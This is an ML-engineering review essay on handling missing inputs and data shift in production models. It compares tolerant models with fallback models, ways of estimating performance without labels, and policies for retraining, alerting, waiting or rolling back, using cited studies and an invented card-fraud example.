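The two designs are extremes of this method. A very large penalty on the adjustments makes every pattern use the same weights, as in a single model that fills gaps with zero. A very large penalty on the common weights gives each pattern its own model. Stempfle and colleagues also prove, for normally distributed features and a linear outcome, that a feature needs no adjustment if it is independent of every missing feature given all the other features. Many weights can therefore stay the same during an outage.

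They compared the methods on two medical datasets. One task was to predict Alzheimer's patients' scores on a cognitive test two years later, and the other was to predict how ill hospital patients were. The table shows each method's R².

| Method | Cognitive test | Severity of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each pattern | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Shared weights with adjustments | 0.66 | 0.53 |
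| One linear model, gaps filled with a constant | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| One neural network, gaps filled with a constant | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the cognitive test, separate models did much worse than a single linear model, which suggests that the patterns of missing data needed little special treatment. On the severity data, the linear model did worst. The researchers had added 25 points to the outcome of every patient without an oxygen measurement, which made the gaps informative, and a linear model without missingness indicators cannot easily use that information. The neural network did best on the severity data, so a single flexible model can match or beat separate linear ones.

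Both designs have trouble with a pattern of missing inputs that was absent from training. In that case, Stempfle and colleagues' program discards more values until the remaining ones match a pattern from training. A fallback system can do the same by choosing a model that needs only some of the inputs still available.

### Reduced models against imputation

The best-known evidence for reduced models is almost twenty years old. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, trained decision trees on complete data from 15 datasets. They then removed the features in the top two levels of each tree from the test cases and compared three ways of coping:

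- **Reduced model:** train a new tree without the missing features. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.76% relative to complete data.
- **Predicted value:** estimate the missing value from the other features and use the original tree. Accuracy fell by 8.73%.
- **Weighted branches:** send the case down every branch of the original tree and average the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases. Accuracy fell by 12.98%.

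The reduced model beat the predicted value on 14 datasets and the weighted branches on 13. It also won on four business datasets with naturally occurring gaps, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

Reduced models did better partly because a tree trained on complete data can ignore a useful substitute. If features A and B both match the outcome perfectly, the tree needs only A. When A fails, the tree has nothing else to use, while a reduced model would have learned to use B. The reduced models' advantage over filling in predicted values was about half as large with logistic regression as with trees. This fits the earlier finding that imputation does less harm when predictions vary smoothly with the inputs.

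These results strongly support preparing a model for missing values, but only weakly support using separate models, because the original trees in the main experiments were trained without missing values. A tolerant model is trained with them, so it could also have learned to use B.

*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods for training boosted decision trees on data with missing values, across 13 prediction tasks. Trees with built-in handling of missing values had an average rank of 4.3, ahead of trees that filled gaps with the mean and added an indicator for missing values, at 5.2. Only methods that combined 100 models ranked better, at 2.6 and 2.8. With 100,000 training rows, the best of these took 369 processor-days per task, compared with 1.9 for a single model with built-in handling.

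The benchmark results therefore support using a tolerant model that needs little compute over elaborate imputation. However, the benchmark included no reduced or pattern-specific models, and its test data had the same kinds of gaps as its training data, so it cannot show how the models would handle a sudden outage.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), a more recent study of sensor data, tested a model that detects events from eight channels. With four channels missing, the model had an AUC of 0.741. Training with randomly removed channels to simulate failures raised this to 0.982, with no loss on complete data. With seven channels missing, the same training raised AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586. A model trained for the remaining channel might have done better, but the comparison did not include one.

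### A closer comparison in advertising

A study of advertising comes closer to a direct test. Some users do not let advertisers use their personal data, so a model must predict their clicks and purchases without it. In *RAMP*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single network trained on requests with and without personal data learns to depend on personal features and then predicts poorly when they are missing.

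They compared three designs. The first is one network trained on complete records and on copies with the personal features masked. The second has two towers, or separate sets of layers, one for requests with personal data and one for requests without it. The towers share the table that turns each input into numbers. The third adds a pathway to the two-tower model that reads only non-personal features. Training penalizes disagreement between this pathway and the two-tower model on requests without personal data. The pathway is needed only during training.

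The next table gives the AUC on a large public dataset from the advertising company Criteo when all the personal features are missing. Each column starts from a different existing network.

| Design | PNN | FCN | FINAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.7813 | 0.7865 | 0.7855 |
| Two towers | 0.7877 | 0.7903 | 0.7883 |
| Two towers and extra pathway | 0.7952 | 0.7921 | 0.7889 |

Separate towers improved the score each time, by 0.003 to 0.006. Changing the single network from PNN to FCN raised it by a similar amount, 0.005. On an industrial dataset in which 20% of records actually lacked personal data, two towers scored 0.8139, compared with 0.8138 for the best of 16 single networks and 0.8149 for the complete method. In a live trial, the complete method raised a measure of value to advertisers by more than 3%, but the trial doesn't show how much of this came from the separate towers.

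The results support some specialization when one pattern is common and the system always knows which pattern applies. They do not show that a completely separate fallback would do better, because Liu and colleagues did not test one. Such a model would also lose the shared table of inputs.

*One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) found a similar trade-off in models that fill in missing values. A general model trained on random gaps was the most robust across patterns, while specialized models did better when engineers knew the cause of the gaps in advance. Training one model on the patterns in sequence failed because the model forgot the earlier ones. A tolerant model that is repeatedly trained on new logs may also forget how to handle outages if those logs contain none, so engineers should keep adding simulated outages.

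### Switching, and noticing the fault

A tolerant model needs no switch, but a fallback can respond almost as quickly if the serving code checks for nulls before choosing a model. If engineers must first declare an incident, the main model keeps scoring every payment until they do. Polleti and colleagues call routing trivial once an incident is open and someone has flagged a feature group as unhealthy, but their claim excludes the time needed to flag it.

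A wrong value that looks valid, such as a zero from a failed join, triggers neither the fallback nor the tolerant model's handling of missing inputs. Once somebody finds the fault, engineers can switch to the fallback model or replace the bad values with nulls.

Running the fallback in shadow mode could help them notice sooner. In the earlier failed-join example, a fallback without the activity feature would still predict 1,100 frauds per million payments while the main model's total fell to 800. The totals would diverge in the same way on a quiet day, so the gap shows that the feature has changed but not why.

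Fallbacks and tolerant models differ less in maintenance work than the number of models suggests. Engineers must retrain and test every fallback, but they must also test each new snapshot of a tolerant model under every important pattern of missing inputs. But only a fallback can return predictions when the main model itself is down.

### The fraud model with invented numbers

Suppose an issuer sees 100,000 frauds a year, spread evenly over time. Only the bank data are missing for 1% of payments, only recent activity for 0.3%, and only account history for 0.1%. Activity and history share a feature store, and both are missing for another 0.2%. Other combinations are rare enough to ignore. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the share of frauds each model catches at the same rate of false alarms.

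| Missing inputs | Frauds affected | Unprepared model catches | Tolerant model catches | Fallback catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98,400 | 70% | 70% | Not used |
| Bank data | 1,000 | 45% | 60% | 62% |
| Recent activity | 300 | 30% | 50% | 53% |
| Account history | 100 | 50% | 62% | 63% |
| Activity and history | 200 | 15% | 30% | 40% |

Compared with a year without failures, the unprepared model misses 500 more frauds, the tolerant model 248 and the fallbacks 198. The tolerant model and the fallbacks each prevent at least half of these additional misses, and the difference between them is only 50 frauds.

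A short delay in switching to the fallbacks can reverse that difference. If engineers switch by hand, the unprepared model handles payments until they do. The fallbacks lose their advantage once it has handled more than 50/302, or about 17%, of the payments affected by the outage. In a one-hour outage, that takes about ten minutes.

If training the tolerant model to handle missing inputs lowers its catch rate on complete data by 0.1 percentage points, it misses another 98 frauds a year. If the drop is about 0.26 points, it does no better overall than the unprepared model.

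Saar-Tsechansky and Provost suggest choosing which patterns get their own fallback by multiplying each pattern's probability by the accuracy a reduced model would add. Here, a fallback would catch 20 more frauds than the tolerant model when the bank data are missing, 9 more when activity is missing, 1 more when history is missing, and 20 more when the feature store is down. The feature store fails only a fifth as often as the bank data, but its fallback would catch as many additional frauds because the tolerant model does so badly without both groups.

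An issuer could therefore combine a tolerant main model with two fallbacks and gain 40 of the 50 frauds. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost found on housing data that choosing models by expected gain worked considerably better than choosing models for the most frequent patterns. They add that the gain should be measured against the next-best model already available, which makes the best set hard to find when there are many patterns.

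Detecting failures can matter more than any of these choices. If half of the failures produce plausible wrong values that nobody notices, and these do as much harm as missing values do to the unprepared model, the tolerant model misses 374 extra frauds and the fallbacks miss 349. Choosing the fallbacks would then catch 25 more frauds, while detecting every failure immediately would catch 126 more with the tolerant model and 151 more with the fallbacks.

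### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compared a tolerant model with separate fallbacks on the same real outages. An issuer could make this comparison from its logs if they record what the serving system received for each payment, including errors, old values and the time of every alarm.

For each past outage, engineers would train both designs only on data from before it began, with the same features and tuning effort. They would then replay the logged inputs. The fallback would take over only when the real alarm sounded or the serving code could have detected a null, and the tolerant model would receive an indicator only when the live system could have supplied one. Engineers would score both designs over ordinary days and the whole outage, including the time before anyone noticed it. Adding a two-tower model would show whether any advantage comes from separate layers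 or from an entirely separate model.

The replay should include faults that engineers discovered only later, because a list of declared incidents would make switching look too reliable. It also needs outcomes for payments that the old model would have blocked, which the issuer could get by letting a small random share of them through. The engineers should treat each outage as one observation, because a million payments during a single bank failure give a precise estimate for that failure but little information about the next one.

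## When data shift, should one repair, retrain, wait or revert?

When an alarm shows that some inputs have shifted, engineers can repair the pipeline, retrain the model, wait for more evidence, or revert to an earlier version. But the alarm does not show what caused the shift or how much harm it is doing, whereas engineers replaying a past outage already know what went wrong.

A shift in the data may not harm the model. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the earlier and later halves of a public set of 590,000 card payments. A standard test found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted, but the fraud model's performance did not fall consistently. A card issuer that retrained because of that test result would probably have gained nothing.

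In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest and colleagues propose a fixed order for finding the cause of a shift. Engineers first look for the subsystem whose output changed although its inputs did not, then search inside it for a faulty component. They consider outside events, such as a holiday, only after ruling out internal faults. If no known event explains the shift, the cause remains unknown. The paper illustrates the method with worked examples but does not test it on a live system.

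### Estimating the harm before labels arrive

Without recent labels, engineers can only estimate the model's current performance from older, labelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that this is impossible without an assumption about the kind of shift, because the same older data and new inputs can fit two different error rates.

*Importance weighting* assumes that the population has changed but the relation between recorded features and outcomes has not. It weights each old case by the present share of such cases divided by their old share, then measures performance on the weighted cases.

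*Optimal transport* assumes that the recorded features have changed while the outcomes have not. It matches new cases with old ones so that the total difference in feature values is as small as possible, then gives each new case the label of its matching old case. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) calls such a shift label-preserving and shows that the resulting estimate is close to the truth when the assumption nearly holds.

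The earlier fraud example shows how importance weighting and optimal transport differ. On a normal day, 400,000 of a million payments are active, meaning that they follow recent activity, and these include 800 frauds. The other 600,000 include 300. On the quiet day and after the failed join, the system records only 200,000 payments as active. Importance weighting multiplies the normal day's active payments by 0.2/0.4 and the others by 0.8/0.6, which gives an estimate of 400 + 400 = 800 frauds. This is right for the quiet day but 300 too low for the failed join. Optimal transport pairs 200,000 payments now recorded as inactive with active ones from the normal day, so its estimate stays at 1,100 frauds, which is right for the failed join but 300 too high for the quiet day.

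In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues measured the same effect with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated a change in behavior by oversampling less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the records. They estimated the model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

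| Simulated shift | Assume F1 has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one cause but did worse than no method for the other. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the smallest error, probably because the two changes pushed F1 in opposite directions. Engineers could not count on the changes offsetting each other in a real incident.

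### Reproducing the fault on old data

Leest and colleagues' remedy is to recreate both changes on old data whose labels are known. It has four steps:

1. **Read the pipeline's records.** These show, for example, which joins failed, how old each stored value was, and which version of the code produced it.
2. **Apply the same faults to the old data.** If 30% of joins now fail, the engineers make 30% of the old joins fail and fill the gaps as the live system does. For a stale feature, they look up the value that an equally late system would have served.
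3. **Reweight the old cases to match the present population.** For this they use only features that the faults have not touched, or only records that escaped the fault.
4. **Run the model and compare its predictions with the known labels.** A second run, with one fault removed, estimates the gain from repairing that fault.

Suppose that half of all joins fail at random on the quiet day. The system records only 100,000 payments as active, and the model predicts 650 frauds instead of the true 800. Importance weighting also gives 650, so it does not reveal the error, while optimal transport gives 1,100. If each failed join is flagged, engineers can see that 20% of the payments with a working join are active. They reweight the old data to 20%, which gives the correct 800 frauds. When they then erase half of the joins in the reweighted data and run the model, it predicts 650. This test shows that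 the model's total is 150 too low and that repairing the join would correct it.

This example works because the joins fail at random. If they failed more often for foreign cards, the payments with a working join would no longer represent all customers.

The main experiments used the 12 TableShift datasets and three cases with dates: subscriber churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. The researchers added simulated faults to data whose population had also changed. The next table gives the average error in F1, in hundredths, when the fault was missing values.

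| What the estimate reproduces | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes no change) | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Population change only | 3.80 | 9.51 | 3.29 |
| Fault only | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 |
| Population change and fault | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best, but not for the loan model's F1. The average error on the churn data was still nearly 0.07, which could easily hide a fall in F1 from 0.60 to 0.55.

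The estimates of repair gains were more accurate. For missing values in the churn data, their average error was 0.0155, compared with 0.0325 when assuming that repair would gain nothing. Reweighting for the present population reduced this error for every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure. Comparing two runs on the same old cases may be more reliable because some errors affect both runs and cancel out.

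These tests assumed that the engineers knew about every fault. In a further experiment, four faults occurred at once and the engineers had records of only some of them. The errors shrank as the number of known faults grew. With only one known fault, the method estimated present performance more accurately than importance weighting did on every dataset and measure. It also estimated the gain from a repair more accurately than assuming no gain, even when the engineers knew only about the fault they were considering repairing. A company can therefore benefit from flagging its most important joins before it has instrumented the whole pipeline. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

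Another test followed the churn model through twelve simulated weeks with five faults, while labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the join to the user profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment code did more damage. In week 12, restoring a stale activity feature would have lowered F1, because recall would have fallen by more than precision rose. The method's estimate failed badly once, missing a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled.

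These results support repairing faults in order of estimated gain rather than alarm size. They do not show that repair is enough when behavior has also changed.

### When a retraining run pays for itself

If a model has fallen behind a real change, engineers can compare the cost of retraining with the cost of the errors it would prevent. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* measures both in the same unit. The utility of a policy is

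U = correct predictions − C_r N_r − C_a N_a − C_b N_b,

where N_r, N_a and N_b count the retraining runs, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the cost of one such action in prediction errors. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining run, and a rollback 20%.

Suppose a retraining run costs as much as 100 errors and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. The run breaks even after 100/0.02, or 5,000, predictions. Over 10,000 predictions, the new model makes 200 fewer errors, so retraining saves more than it costs. Over 4,000 predictions, it makes only 80 fewer, so the issuer should keep the old model.

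The number of predictions therefore matters as much as the price of a training run. Suppose a run costs as much as 100 errors. The European bank described earlier scores 4.2 million payments a day, so an accuracy gain of 0.0024 percentage points would recover that cost within a day. For such a bank, late labels and the risk of releasing a bad model are bigger obstacles than the cost of training. A factory that makes 1,000 predictions a month would need five months to recover the same cost, even with a gain of 2 percentage points.

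### A policy that combines three responses

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* also tests a policy that chooses among these actions automatically. It retrains only when three conditions hold:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated beginning of the change and covers 2,700 cases by default.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points by default, since before the change.

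If there is an alarm but one of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts an engineer and keeps the current model in service.

Each retrained model must pass a two-stage canary. It first receives 20% of the traffic until 300 of its cases have labels. It then receives all the traffic until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The policy reverts to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives corrupted inputs.

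The new model can replace the old one permanently only if it also does well enough on the cases where exactly one of the two is right. If the new model is right in *a* of these cases and the old one in *b*, the policy requires (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*) to be at least 1. With 100 such cases, 56 against 44 gives 1.2, which is enough, but 54 against 46 gives only 0.8.

After a rollback, the policy blocks retraining for a time that depends on the cause of the rollback. If the inputs were corrupted, it imposes a hard hold, which ends after 200 clean cases in a row or when a long time limit expires. If the new model was not good enough, the hold is shorter and soft, and the policy can lift it early if accuracy collapses while the inputs are clean and labels are available.

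These precautions delay the new model. In the study, labels arrive 800 cases late, so about 2,690 cases pass between a change and the start of retraining. The canary takes another 3,700. If the next change comes after 10,000 cases and the new model is again 2 points better, releasing it without a canary would prevent about 146 errors. With the canary, the new model handles only a fifth of the traffic for 2,300 cases and prevents about 109 errors, barely more than the 100 needed to justify retraining. If the next change came after 9,000 cases, it would prevent fewer than 100.

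#### Results on 13 streams

The researchers tested the policy on eight public data streams and five more they made by adding changes or corruption to those streams. They compared it with six alternatives: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm, only sending alerts, retraining at every alarm with a canary, and a cost-aware rule. The cost-aware rule retrains after an alarm if the accuracy lost times the average number of cases between alarms is at least the cost of a retraining run.

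The combined policy did not do best in general, although they had expected it to. When a retraining run cost as much as one error, either scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had or tied for the highest average utility on every stream. At costs of up to 10 errors, the cost-aware rule also beat the combined policy on 10 of the 13 streams.

The combined policy did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams it clearly beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and never retraining, all within a limited range of costs.

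| Stream | Cost of one run, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corruption followed by an abrupt change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Electricity prices, with an abrupt change | 237 to 961 |
| Forest cover, original data | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with a gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |

Frequent retraining is the better choice when the retraining cost is below each range, and never retraining is better when the cost is above it. The four streams come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes. With a different learning algorithm, the combined policy lost to alarm-triggered retraining on the first stream, even at a retraining cost of 100.

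Removing the canary from the combined policy raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining run was penalized as one error. On the original forest data, the policy without a canary retrained 99 times instead of about 61 and made roughly 14,000 more correct predictions. The canary had rejected or delayed many models that would have helped. Rollbacks can only happen during the canary, so this test removed both safeguards and cannot show which one had lowered utility. With a larger penalty per run, the extra retraining might not have been worthwhile.

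This is evidence against routinely testing every new model so strictly when retraining takes few resources. It is less informative about rare, severe failures, because the study weighted all errors equally. An issuer might accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid one model that blocks thousands of honest customers. But the study gives only limited support for using a canary to guard against such failures. Adding one to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams.

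### Spending a limited number of retraining runs

Some companies have the budget for only a fixed number of retraining runs. Dasari gave each policy 5, 10 or 20 runs over streams of 10,000 cases, with one kind of change starting halfway through. A new model entered service only after a delay, and no other run could start in the meantime. The table shows average accuracy after the change for a simple linear model that learned only when retrained.

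| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly for abrupt and gradual changes. The advantage of alarms for recurring changes could have been due to chance.

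The alarms did badly mainly because they used the budget poorly. With short delays, the threshold rule used an average of 11.7 runs on random noise before the change and had none left afterwards. ADWIN used too little of its budget, only 30% when the change was gradual. Longer delays raised the threshold rule's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7% because they stopped it from using its runs so quickly. The test suited a fixed schedule, which always kept about half of its runs for the second half of the stream.

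Delays can also cause scheduled runs to be skipped. With 20 runs, one was due every 500 cases, but a run with the longest standard delay took 520 cases, so only every second run took place, about ten in total. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the total time for training and release shorter than the interval between runs.

Dasari also tested models that learned a little from every new case. For these models, no retraining policy beat never retraining by enough to matter in practice. This favors continuous updating over complicated rules for when to retrain, but the result is for a linear model whose labels arrive immediately. A fraud model that waits weeks for labels cannot update this way.

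Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, address the problem of a budget that runs out too early. Their rule keeps a running debt, Q. If an update costs λ and the budget allows an average of λ̄ per step, the debt after each step is

Q_new = max(0, Q + λ − λ̄) with an update, or max(0, Q − λ̄) without one.

The rule updates the model when the estimated benefit, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds λQ + ½(λ² − 2λ̄λ), where λ is the resources an update uses, λ̄ is the budget per step and Q is the current debt. Suppose an update uses 1 unit of resources and the budget is 0.1 units per step. With no debt, the weighted benefit must exceed 0.4. An update raises the debt to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.3, and the threshold takes nine steps without an update to return to 0.4. A false alarm therefore makes the next update harder to trigger for a while, but it cannot use up the whole budget.

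Piaseczny and colleagues prove a limit on how far resource use can exceed the budget. In tests on three image datasets and one text dataset, their rule was more accurate than four simpler policies. The rule uses the model's recent losses to estimate the benefit, so it also needs labels to arrive promptly.

Regol and colleagues' forecasting method assigns a cost to each retraining run instead of fixing the number of runs. On the electricity data, when the cost per run was high, the method's combined cost of errors and retraining was 2.69, almost the same as the 2.68 of the best schedule in hindsight. When the cost per run was low, the method's combined cost was 2.24 and the best schedule's was 1.93, so the method retrained too cautiously. Moderate errors in the estimated cost per run did little harm, which matters because companies seldom know that cost exactly.

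None of these three studies included repairing the data or rolling back a model. They help an engineer decide when to retrain once a real change is the likely cause.

### When to wait, and when to revert

The case for waiting depends on how long shifts tend to last. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) studied how to spend a limited training budget when conditions change suddenly. They prove that training as hard as possible right after a change, then stopping, is the best fixed plan only if the expected time until the next change shrinks as current conditions persist.

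The opposite can easily happen when faults and real changes are mixed. Suppose half of all shifts are faults that last an hour on average, and half are real changes that last 100 days on average. A new shift will last about 50 days on average, but one that is still present after a day will last about another 100. Waiting a day therefore avoids retraining for most of the faults and loses only about 1% of the benefit of retraining for the real changes. The theory assumes that new data are available for training immediately, so waiting loses even less when labels arrive late.

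The combined policy in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* waited more often than alarm-triggered retraining. On the stream with an abrupt change, it retrained an average of twice before the change, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of those early runs may have been useful, since the original data also drifted. When one retraining run counted as much as one error, the combined policy had the lower utility on four of the five streams with added changes or corruption. Waiting reduces the number of retraining runs, but it helps overall only if they are expensive or likely to make the model worse.

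Reverting should help most when a model has learned from corrupted data. The researchers designed one stream to test this, with corruption too subtle for the input checks to catch. In 22 of 30 runs, the policy rolled back models after the corruption began. But it made over 20,000 fewer correct predictions than either scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining, a shortfall of more than 4% of all predictions. The researchers attribute similar losses on a related stream partly to the policy's smaller training sets.

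The design of the stream could also explain this result. The corruption never ended, so a model trained on corrupted inputs went on receiving similar ones. In the earlier example of the failed join, retraining on the faulty data corrected the predicted total while the join was broken, but made it too high after the repair. Reverting is therefore right once the fault has been repaired, but can be wrong while the fault continues.

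An engineer whose labels arrive quickly could retrain during a long fault, keep the old snapshot, and restore it when the fault is repaired. A card issuer whose labels take weeks cannot do this for a one-day fault. It can repair the join, use a fallback in the meantime, and mark the affected payments so that a later training run leaves them out.
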